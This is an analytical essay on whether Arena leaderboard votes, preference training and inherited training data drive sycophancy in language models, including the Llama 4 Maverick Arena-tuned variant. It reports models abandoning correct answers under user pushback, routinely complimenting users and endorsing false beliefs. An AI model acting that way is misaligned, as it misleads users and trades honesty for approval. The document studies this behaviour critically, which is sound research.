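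Much of this deference is a response to the mere mention of an answer, without any endorsement. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Compared with a mere mention, the user's own opinion added about one unit of log-odds in the pretrained models, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. Later training raised this addition to between two and four units in three model families and left it about the same in the Llama models.

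The pattern changed when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly gave up 20% or fewer of their correct answers, even low-confidence ones. The finished models generally gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user instead replied "I think the answer is" and named a wrong option, the finished models switched to it 61 to 100% of the time. The same sentence had moved them only 12 to 52% of the time when it came before the question.

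Models give way to objections mostly because of later training, but not necessarily because of preference training. Tülu 3 gave way most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced this tendency. In OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the tendency grew at every stage.

### Why other studies point to different stages

In one study, most of the increase in sycophancy came during preference training. Blank, Ying and colleagues, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 a thousand factual questions that it could answer, then challenged each answer in eleven ways. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues tested the same model and found only a small rise at that stage, from 60.5% to 63.8%.

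The strength of the pressure probably explains much of the gap. In the study with the smaller increase, the rebuttals named a wrong answer and often argued for it, so the SFT checkpoint already gave way most of the time. Most challenges in the other study were plain objections, which left more room for an increase. When Blank and colleagues also tried challenges that named a wrong answer, every model gave way more often.

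As in their experiment on Tülu 3, the cause involved no preference for agreement. For nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers didn't ask anyone which answer was better. They labelled the answer from a large model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, as chosen and the answer from its much smaller sibling, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. DPO then teaches the student whatever distinguishes the two. The reward that best explains such labels for an answer *y* is

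r(y) = ln(P_large(y) / P_small(y))

where the two probabilities are those that the large and small models give to that answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure, so the student learned to do the same. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 versions trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

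A judge model found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. These results seem to conflict with the finding that chosen answers lie further along the sycophancy direction. Both can be true if the direction partly reflects which model wrote an answer, even when the answer doesn't agree with the user.

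Another study links the problem to later training in general. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared pretrained and finished models from five families, using misleading cues such as a wrong suggestion or wrongly answered examples. In four families, the pretrained model switched to the wrong answer at most 4% as often as the finished one. Llama's pretrained model switched 11 times, and its finished version nearly 6,000 times. The study included no checkpoints in between, so its results can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training.

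It also counted changed answers without separating push from lead. That may be one reason it found so little deference in pretrained models, but it can't be the only one, because Yao and colleagues found that a suggestion placed before the question often changed pretrained models' answers more easily than finished models' answers. The two studies used different prompts and cues, and neither shows which of these explains why their results differ.

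*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), by Genadi and colleagues, reports a contrary result. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge. A pretrained model only continues a text, so the way a researcher lays out the conversation can make a retraction the natural next line. In the rebuttal test of Yang and colleagues, the pretrained models' prompt ended with the words "Revised Answer:" whenever the user had objected to an earlier answer. That wording encourages a change, which may be one reason those models scored so high.

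The disagreement matters less for leaderboards because OLMo 3 shows that sycophancy can rise during preference training without any votes from people. A rise at that stage is therefore not enough to show that votes cause sycophancy.

### Whether Arena influenced these recipes

Yang and colleagues list the datasets they scored for each model, including 63 used for SFT and 13 for preference training. None is named after Arena or LMSYS, the group that ran Arena. That makes heavy use of Arena conversations unlikely, but a mixed dataset could still include Arena prompts under another name.

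The lists also don't show which tests the developers watched while they adjusted their training recipes. A team that never used Arena votes could still have kept whichever version did best on ArenaHard or another automatic test that imitates Arena. Leaderboards could have influenced training somewhat in this way, even at an organisation with no chance of ranking high.

A larger problem is that these preference stages made little or no use of human votes. OLMo 3 was trained on the pairs that its developers labelled by model size and on a similar number that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had judged. A GPT model also judged the pairs for Tülu 3. SmolLM3 was trained on two versions of Tülu 3's collection, one of which included answers from the two Qwen models, so the three families also aren't fully independent.

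The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* is therefore broader than the study's evidence. In the study, training on AI judgments and on differences between models added little sycophancy on average. Training on Arena votes could have a different effect, particularly if Arena visitors reward approval more than GPT-4.1 does.

The researchers scored one set of human votes, covering about 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies. The reply that users preferred lay further along the sycophancy direction in about 52% of pairs, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. But people wrote all of those replies, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would treat an assistant's flattery.

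### Flattery inherited from other assistants

Even if no Arena data entered these recipes directly, it could have influenced them through the example answers. Yang and colleagues concede that commercial-grade models wrote a sizable portion of the SFT data, and that those models had themselves been through preference training. If votes had made those models flatter users, a new model trained on their answers would do the same right after SFT, and a stage-by-stage test would wrongly suggest that preferences were not the cause.

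Such borrowing is common. Five of SmolLM3's 22 SFT datasets have Qwen3-32B in their names. Before SFT, OLMo 3 was trained on reasoning written by Google's Gemini, and both Allen Institute models were trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

Models may pick up habits from earlier assistants even during pretraining. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen2.5 was the only pretrained model that followed misleading cues as readily as a finished assistant. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. The researchers mention this as a possible reason but couldn't test it. If they are right, a pretrained model no longer reliably shows how a model behaves before anyone's preferences have shaped it.

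There is some experimental support for the idea that models inherit sycophancy from the answers they imitate. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint to imitate only the chosen answers from its preference data. Its sycophancy rose, but by less than half of the 20 points that DPO had added. Those answers contained almost no visible agreement with the user, so the experiment probably understates what a model would learn from answers that openly praise the user. It also measured whether the model abandoned its answers, not whether it praised the user.

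The results for the sycophancy direction are less clear. Volunteers wrote the answers in OpenAssistant, which scored below the average for all training data in both Allen Institute models. That is consistent with inheritance. But WildChat, whose answers came from ChatGPT, scored slightly below the average SFT dataset in both. Yang and colleagues also warn that differences in style between human and machine writing can shift the scores on their own.

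Blaming Arena for flattery in these models would require evidence that the companies whose assistants wrote the borrowed answers had tuned those assistants for Arena, and that the tuning had made them flatter more. The stage-by-stage studies can't provide that evidence because the companies keep their training recipes secret. The assistants also learned from hired raters and often from user signals, and no one can tell from the borrowed answers which of these influences made them flattering. A controlled comparison would avoid the problem by starting from example answers that no assistant had written.

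If Arena did contribute in this way, closing it would not remove the effect, because the answers are already in public datasets and developers will keep training new models to imitate them.

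## What Arena voters reward, with and without style control

Arena votes can make assistants more flattering only if voters prefer flattery or something that tends to accompany it. Arena's organisers have twice estimated how much of a model's score comes from its style, first in August 2024 for length and formatting, then in April 2025 with tone and emoji added. Neither analysis measured compliments, so evidence on flattery has to come from other researchers who used the same votes.

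### Removing length and formatting from the score

An ordinary Arena score explains each vote by the strengths of the two models. Li and colleagues kept those strengths and added four terms for the style of the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The four z's are the differences between the answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. If every γ were zero, this would be the usual Bradley-Terry formula.

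Each z starts as a relative difference:

z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

For length, the amounts are counts of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The researchers then normalise the differences so that the four coefficients are comparable.

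The fit estimates the strengths and the γs together. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in length and formatting. If models win more often in battles where they happen to write more, the length coefficient rises, and only the success that length doesn't explain counts toward a model's strength. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

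The original post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, gives coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. That equals about 43 rating points, compared with about 5 for a one-unit increase in lists. Without the length term, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

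| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With style control, the small models from OpenAI and xAI fell in the rankings, and Anthropic's models rose. LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at sixth, and even on hard prompts it moved only from fourth to third. On those prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

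ChatGPT-4o-latest kept first place under every adjustment, so its lead didn't depend on long or heavily formatted answers. It could still have depended on flattery, because the adjusted score includes any votes the model won by complimenting users.

### Adding tone and emoji

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to tone. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each model's side of a conversation as one of five tones, ignoring the user's messages. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and highly encouraging, "positive" meant friendly, supportive and slightly cheerful, and "neutral" meant calm and factual. The two negative tones ranged from slightly dismissive to angry or sarcastic.

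They added a term for each tone and one for the number of emoji. They also ran an ablation, refitting the model without the length and formatting features.

| Feature | Coefficient with all features | Coefficient with tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
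| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Number of emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |

Warm answers did better than neutral ones in both versions, but the gap was larger when the formula did not adjust for length and formatting. Some of the apparent appeal of warmth therefore comes from warm answers being longer or more elaborately formatted. The coefficient for emoji on their own is slightly negative, so voters who like an emoji-filled answer seem to like its enthusiasm or its length.

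With all the adjustments in place, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on Arena, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Much of the fall may have come from length, because the coefficient for length is more than eight times the one for a very positive tone. The adjusted ranking removes both effects at once, so it doesn't show that voters had been rewarding Grok and Llama for their warmth.

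### What the 64% win rate is worth

The most striking result in the same analysis is a simple win rate. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time. On Arena's scale that is

400 × log₁₀(0.637 / 0.363) ≈ 98 points

which is more than the 57 points between first and ninth place in LMArena's sample table. About 60 points come from the step from neutral to positive, since positive answers beat neutral ones 58.6% of the time. The further step from positive to very positive is worth about 35. Most of the gain therefore comes from ordinary friendliness and not from gushing.

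These win rates compare answers that happened to be enthusiastic with answers that happened to be neutral, without adjusting for which models wrote them, so they don't measure the effect of changing an answer's tone. Chen and colleagues note that recent models seem more expressive than their predecessors. Recent models are usually better as well, so a newer model could win because of its ability when the cause appeared to be its cheerful tone.

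Answers that differ in tone can also differ in correctness. In LMArena's published example of a neutral answer, the user asks for a ten-word sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last, and the model produces nine words of the wrong lengths. In the example of a negative answer, Sally has three brothers, who each have two sisters. The model says Sally has seven sisters, but she has one. A voter who rejected either answer may have done so because of the error rather than the tone.

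The coefficients can be used to estimate roughly how much of the 98 points remains after adjustment. Suppose 10% of answers are very positive and half are neutral, the tones of the two answers in a pair are independent, and one unit of each feature is again one standard deviation. A very positive answer would then have about a 28-point advantage over a neutral one after adjusting for model strength, and about 18 points after also adjusting for length and formatting. The shares are invented, but if 5% or 20% of answers were very positive, the last figure would still be between 15 and 22 points.

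An advantage of 18 points is small, but in LMArena's sample table it separated fourth place from tenth. The estimate may not be causal. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that positive answers may tend to be better. For instance, a model's answer may sound more cheerful when it has solved the user's problem.

Very negative answers did better than expected, beating neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some users asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me", and voted for the model that complied. Those votes would still reward a model for giving users what they want, but not for flattering them.

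In LMArena's own example, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replies that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. Gemini labelled the reply very negative, although it correctly rejects a false premise. If such answers make up much of the category, its good record suggests that some voters accept blunt correction. The researchers don't report how many battles involved each tone, so the result could also reflect a small and unusual set of conversations.

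### A sycophancy score that predicted nothing

Liu (2026), an individual analyst, tried to test flattery more directly by fitting a logistic regression to about 98,000 Arena battles. The regression used 11 features of the text, including word count, formatting, and scores for hedging and sycophancy.

Given one win and one loss picked at random, the regression on all 11 features ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor by far. The sycophancy score added no detectable predictive power (p = 0.72). If the score had no relation to winning, chance alone would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero 72% of the time.

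This is some evidence against the idea that flattering phrases are an easy way to win votes. But its strength depends on how the sycophancy score works, which Liu doesn't explain. Liu describes the features as basic properties of the text, with no access to its meaning, so the score is probably based on particular words or phrases. Such a score would miss an answer that praises a weak business plan as visionary in words the score doesn't include. It would also count "Great question!" as sycophantic even when the praise was deserved. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller than it is.

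The regression also did not control for which models were being compared. If weaker models used more flattering phrases, their losses could hide a preference for flattery among voters. The regression also pooled all subjects. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that over-praise varies greatly by subject, so an effect limited to personal conversations could disappear in the average. Liu gives neither the size of the coefficient nor a margin of error, so a modest effect remains possible.

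A second test covered only battles between evenly matched models, whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these battles, the models' win rates predicted the winner hardly better than chance, scoring 0.53 on the same measure, while the text features did slightly better, at 0.585. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, and paragraph structure and bullet points became more important. Manner seems to matter relatively more near the top of the ranking, where many models are about equally good. Liu doesn't report whether the sycophancy score started to matter in these battles, which would matter to a company competing for first place.

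### Arena votes against other preference data

As training data, Arena votes are worse than the alternatives only if Arena's voters favour flattery more than other people do.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the most useful comparison. It uses 10,000 English Arena conversations from June to August 2024 and two other collections. MultiPref contains 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by two expert and two non-expert annotators. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations, mostly about controversial topics and values. For each of 40 traits, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which answer in a pair showed more of it, or to mark the trait as not applicable.

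The researchers then calculated how strongly people's choices went with each trait:

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait than the other. The agreement score κ equals 2 × (win rate) − 1, where the win rate is how often people choose the answer with more of the trait. κ is 0 if they choose it half the time and 1 if they always choose it. The table gives the results for the traits closest to flattery and sycophancy.

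| The answer that … | Wins on Arena | Wins in MultiPref | Wins in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| compliments the user's question more | 56.5% | 73.5% | 57.5% |
| has a friendlier tone | 53% | 71% | 61.5% |
| is more empathetic | 53.5% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| is more enthusiastic | 58.5% | 73% | 56% |
| agrees more with the user | 65.5% | 52% | 56% |
| agrees even if the user is factually wrong | 64.5% | 32% | 46% |
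| reinforces the user's beliefs more | 68% | 50% | 56.5% |

MultiPref's annotators chose the more complimentary answer almost three times out of four, while Arena's voters did so only a little more than half the time, the opposite of what the leaderboard explanation predicts. The log odds give a reward gap of about 0.26 on Arena and 1.02 in MultiPref. For the model in the earlier examples, which starts at 40% with β at 1, Arena's gap would raise the share of flattering answers to about 46%, and MultiPref's to about 65%. A developer who trained on Arena votes instead of MultiPref could end up with a less complimentary model.

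Arena looks worse than MultiPref on agreement with factual errors. Its voters usually preferred the answer that went along with the error, while MultiPref's annotators usually rejected it. Those same annotators rewarded friendliness, which shows that warmth and agreement are separate. A measure of tone, such as sentiment control, would not have distinguished the two.

MultiPref's annotators judged answers to prompts from earlier datasets, including some from Arena, while Arena's voters and PRISM's participants judged answers to their own prompts. PRISM's results on agreement fall between the other two. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but it isn't a test of it, because the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers.

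These win rates have the same weakness as the 64% for tone, because complimentary answers may also be longer or better. Length could matter a lot in MultiPref, where the longer answer won 67.5% of the time, compared with 58% on Arena. The two answers differed in whether they agreed with a factual error in only about 5% of Arena pairs.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Findeis and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against those of two human annotators for ten traits, but none involved compliments or agreement. More reassuringly, in a separate check comparing recent assistants with GPT-4o, labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 gave results close to Gemini's on which ones complimented the user more.

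Other hired raters may be no stricter than Arena's voters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted inappropriate agreement, where an answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. On Arena, only the preferred answer had this fault in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 8.8%. Among Anthropic's hired raters, the shares were 8.8% and 6.4%, a slightly larger gap. In Community Alignment, the two shares were almost equal.

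The same study found that Arena voters punished unwarranted disagreement more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement. In 6.3% of pairs, only the rejected answer challenged a valid claim, while in 2.2% only the preferred answer did. Some of the general preference for agreeable answers is therefore reasonable, because people dislike being told they are wrong when they are right.

Voters' preferences also varied with the user's attitude. When a claim was false but the user seemed open to disagreement, Arena voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points, while Anthropic's raters preferred the more agreeable one by 6.7. Arena had the largest share of users who didn't seem open to disagreement, so its overall margin depends partly on which users it attracts and what they want to hear.

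Small differences between these datasets don't mean much, though, because the ranking depends on which model does the grading. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the overall preference for agreeable answers was slightly larger among Anthropic's raters than on Arena. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was smaller among Anthropic's raters, at 7.1 points against 10.2 on Arena. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, both were 9.2 points. The finding that Community Alignment had the smallest preference is more dependable because it held under all three graders.

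Flattery is likely to matter most in personal advice, and *ELEPHANT* (2025) examines 1,404 requests for it from three datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. About two-thirds of the requests came from PRISM, so the preference for validation is not unique to Arena.

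### The critics and Arena's reply

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and so competes with Arena, argues that people vote too carelessly on Arena for their votes to be worth adjusting. It says the voters are unpaid and unsupervised, skim two answers for a couple of seconds, and choose the one that looks more impressive. Its staff examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one.

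The 52% figure is doubtful. If voters chose at random, a careful judge who picked one winner for each pair would disagree with them about half the time. A 52% disagreement rate would therefore suggest that the votes contain no information, but Liu found that a model's overall strength predicts the winner fairly well when the models are unevenly matched. Surge AI doesn't explain how it selected the 500 votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. Its two published examples show that voters sometimes reward errors, but not how often.

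Careful annotators may not have very different tastes either. In the data of Findeis and colleagues, MultiPref's annotators preferred long answers, structured formatting and bold text more strongly than Arena's voters did. The experts among them shared these preferences, though somewhat less strongly than the non-experts. MultiPref's annotators did choose the more factually correct answer more often, 75.5% of the time against 67.5% on Arena, which supports part of Surge AI's complaint. But that difference is uncertain, because Gemini labelled which answers were more correct, and its labels matched human ones only 64% of the time.

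Software engineer Sean Goedecke explains more persuasively why manner matters. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, he argues that people can no longer easily judge the content of good answers. He asked two models about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India and got two long, detailed replies that broadly agreed but emphasised different points. He couldn't tell which was better. A voter in that position has little to go on except length, polish and friendliness. Liu's result for evenly matched models is consistent with this.

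Goedecke also distinguishes judging an answer from using one. Someone with a broken program will return to the model that fixes it, even if a chattier model would have won their vote. If he is right, feedback from people using models for work should reward charm without substance less than Arena votes do. The argument is weaker for people who want company or reassurance, because approving answers may be part of what brings them back.

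Arena holds that the way an answer is written is a legitimate part of what people prefer. Li and colleagues present style control as a way to see style and substance separately, and Arena has since made the adjusted ranking its default. Surge AI dismisses such corrections as an attempt to get rigour out of bad data. Surge is right that these corrections can remove only the average effect of features that someone has thought to measure. If voters reward agreement with their mistakes, neither style control nor sentiment control will remove that reward.

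The corrections can also remove too much. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. Similarly, a warm reply to someone who is grieving may be the better one, and adjusting for warmth would then penalise a model for responding well. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, which could show how votes change when only the style of an answer changes.

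### From what voters reward to what developers do

A company could have raised its Arena score without making its model more flattering. Findeis and colleagues found that in the 71% of pairs where one answer had more structured formatting, that answer won 62% of the time. In only 17% of pairs was one answer more complimentary, and that answer won 56.5% of the time. A team that studied the votes would have found formatting a more promising target than compliments.

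The team could still have increased flattery without aiming to. If longer and more enthusiastic answers also tend to contain more praise, training on Arena votes would increase length, enthusiasm and praise together. Finding out whether that happened requires comparing a version of a model built for Arena with another version of the same model, because the votes alone aren't enough.

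## Llama 4 Maverick in its leaderboard version and its released version

In April 2025, Meta released one version of Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and entered another on Arena, which it had tuned to win votes. Because both came from the same company at the same time, neither Meta's general attitude to flattery nor an industry-wide trend can explain a difference between them. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on leaderboard pressure, although Meta did not plan it as one and has not publicly explained how it tuned the Arena version.

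### From second place to 32nd

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April. Its Arena entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, held second place, but people who tried the released version found that it behaved differently. By 7 April, Meta had acknowledged that the entry was an "experimental chat version", according to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven results on services that were still setting up the new models. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets. That denial has little bearing here, because Arena has no fixed set of answers to memorise, and a company can tune a model to the tastes of Arena's visitors without training on a test set.

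On 8 April, Arena announced that it was publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also added the released version to the site, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

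The drop of thirty places exaggerates the difference between the two versions. The Decoder points out that neighbouring models often had nearly the same score, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released version's rank is therefore weak evidence that it was a poor assistant, but the drop does show how far a company could move on the leaderboard by entering a different version of the same model.

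Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later confirmed that the tuning was deliberate. In an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which Willison quoted on 1 May, he said it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He had reason to say this, since it makes a low rank look like a matter of principle. Still, the admission is unusually direct for the head of a company that had promoted its Arena result.

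Zuckerberg also said that Meta would rather be guided by what users of its own products say they want and what their behaviour shows they want, though these signals can reward flattery too.

### How the answers differed

With style control, which removes the estimated effect of length and formatting, the Arena version fell from second place to fifth. Its long, heavily formatted answers had helped it, but it still ranked near the top after the adjustment. This three-place drop doesn't show how much of the thirty-place gap between the two versions is due to style, because style control would also move the released version and the models around it. The adjustment also uses an average effect, which may not suit a model with such an extreme style. The remaining advantage could come from flattery, some other aspect of tone, or better content.

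Findeis and colleagues took the prompts from the published battles and had the released version answer them too. They then had Gemini label the pairs of answers for the same 40 traits as in their earlier analysis. Since both versions answered the same prompts, a difference in subject matter can't explain the results.

The researchers' measure of strength amounts here to the share of prompts on which the Arena version shows more of a trait than the released version, minus the share on which it shows less. The table gives the ten traits for which this difference is largest. The last column comes from their analysis of ordinary Arena votes in 2024.

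| Trait | Arena version's margin over the released version | How often the answer with more of the trait won on Arena in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 97 points | 58% |
| Bold and italics | 96 points | 56.5% |
| Enthusiasm | 95 points | 58.5% |
| Active engagement with the user | 95 points | 51% |
| Personal pronouns | 94 points | 48.5% |
| Compliments on the user's question | 92 points | 56.5% |
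| Friendliness | 92 points | 53% |
| Emotion | 87 points | 57.5% |
| Empathy | 84 points | 53.5% |
| Casual language | 83 points | 60% |

A margin of 92 points means that the Arena version complimented the user's question more on 92% to 96% of prompts. In ordinary Arena battles, one answer was more complimentary than the other in only 17% of pairs. The Arena version therefore seems to have praised questions routinely. Praise given to nearly every question can't depend much on whether the question deserves it, so much of this praise was probably flattery.

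The labels record only which answer contained more praise, so a brief "Good question" counts as much as a gushing paragraph if the other answer has no praise. Gemini also labelled several traits at once, and an effusive answer may have influenced its judgment on all of them. The labels are not perfectly consistent, since the Arena version was longer by a margin of 97 points but the released version was more concise by only 75. Still, such errors would have to be very large to remove a margin of 92 points.

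It is harder to tell whether the compliments won votes. The tuning greatly increased the use of personal pronouns, even though the answer with more of them had won slightly less than half the time in 2024. Active engagement had hardly helped answers win. These traits probably increased along with others as part of one chatty manner, and the compliments may have too.

Emoji probably don't explain the model's success, although they attracted much of the criticism and The Decoder reports that they were frequent in the published battles. They are not among the ten traits that differed most between the two versions, so they distinguished the versions less consistently than compliments did. In the earlier analysis of tone, their estimated effect on votes was also slightly negative.

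The comparison provides much less evidence about agreement. Findeis and colleagues list only the ten traits with the highest margins and the ten with the lowest, and none of them concerns agreeing with the user, either in general or when the user is factually wrong. The margins for agreement could therefore be anywhere between 1 and 83 points. The researchers have released their labels, so others can look up the figures. Without those figures, the comparison supports the claim that Meta's tuning produced a more flattering model, but not that it produced one more willing to endorse falsehoods.

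Apart from its effect on tone, the tuning made the leaderboard version follow the requested output format less strictly than the released version, by 14 points. Someone who asks for a bare list and gets a cheerful essay has a worse answer, even if a voter who is only browsing enjoys it.

### What the tuning can be blamed for

The released Maverick is also an assistant and presumably went through Meta's usual preference training. If so, the Arena version's manner came from its extra tuning rather than from that training. This is good evidence that leaderboard pressure can make a model flatter its users more, at least when a company pursues votes directly.

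The Maverick case is weaker evidence that Arena's voters have unusual tastes. Arena's phrase about optimising for human preference could describe almost any preference training. There was no third Maverick tuned just as hard on hired raters' comparisons, and it might have been equally effusive, since MultiPref's annotators favoured compliments more strongly than Arena's voters did. Meta did the extra tuning because it wanted a high rank, but using other people's votes might have led to the same result.

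The Arena version differs from the released one in more than its compliments. Meta may have changed the example answers, the reward model, the length of training or the instructions the model received before each conversation, and each of these would suggest a different remedy. If a hidden instruction to be friendly and thorough caused most of the change, Meta could have removed it quickly, whereas a habit learned in training would need more training to undo.

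Meta released a different version of Maverick from the one it entered on the leaderboard. If Zuckerberg's account is right, people who downloaded Maverick got a model without the Arena tuning. In this case, leaderboard pressure produced a flattering leaderboard entry but didn't change the released model. A company that enters the same model it offers to customers can't as easily keep leaderboard tuning from reaching them.

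The released version may still flatter its users, because the comparison measures only how much the two versions differ. Meta's Llama 2 was already sycophantic in 2023, and the Maverick comparison provides no evidence that Meta had since fixed the problem.

### Private variants and selective disclosure

Meta had tried many models on Arena before it picked an entry. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all of them from March. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 private variants on the main site. They found none from academic laboratories.

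A company that tests several variants this way can publish only the result it likes best. Singh and colleagues call this selective disclosure, and their main complaint is that it inflates scores, because the highest of many scores is probably partly due to luck.

The two tests on the live site involved only a few models. The identical copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them, but this gap is unremarkable because each score had a margin of error of around 20 points. The two different versions scored 38 points apart, with nine models ranked between them. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, since their margins of error only just overlap.

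For larger numbers of variants, the researchers used a simulation. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but their main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't come from the same simulation. The best of 10 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is about 1.9 above. A 100-point gain from 10 variants therefore implies that scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from 20 implies about 27.

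LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* similarly objects that the simulated gains depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It puts the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Even that gain disappears as new visitors vote, because the luck that helped the winner doesn't carry over to new votes.

LMArena's 11 points are a plausible estimate of luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points on Arena's scale. The top scorer among 50 equally good variants would score about 2.25 standard errors above its true strength, or roughly 14 points, which is close to LMArena's figure. Both sides could be right, because LMArena's figure seems to cover only luck, while a wider spread would also include real differences between variants.

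Those real differences matter more for flattery. LMArena argues that any larger gain has to come from "substantial model improvements", and that it is good to help developers find their best model. But the best model on Arena is the one voters prefer. If they prefer a variant partly because it flatters them, it will keep its lead as new votes come in.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues believe only some companies knew they could test many variants at once. LMArena replies that it published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer may test models under them if there is capacity. It adds that it had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025 for Cohere, where several of the researchers work. It does not dispute the count of 27. It also says it has always published results only for publicly available models, but the version of Maverick that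 took second place was not publicly available.

Private testing can also supply training data. In their own trial, Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. A developer that fine-tunes on such prompts can get better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask. LMArena accepts less of this argument, because the researchers' fine-tuning experiment used an AI judge instead of visitors' votes.

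### How selection alone could favour flattery

A company could end up with a more flattering model even if it never trained on a single vote. Suppose that its variants differ in both flattery and Arena score, and that the more flattering ones tend to score somewhat higher. If both follow a normal distribution with a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected flattery is

winner's extra flattery = ρ × winner's lead over the average score

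with both quantities in standard deviations. On average, the best of 27 independent draws lies about 2 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.3, which is modest, the winner would be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the average variant. It would not flatter more every time, but it would do so in about 73% of such contests.

The effect on users depends on how much the variants differ in flattery. If they flatter in 40% of their answers on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the winner can be expected to flatter in 46%. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, that figure is about 41%. A company that tests 27 nearly identical models therefore can't increase flattery much by picking the winner, whatever its voters like.

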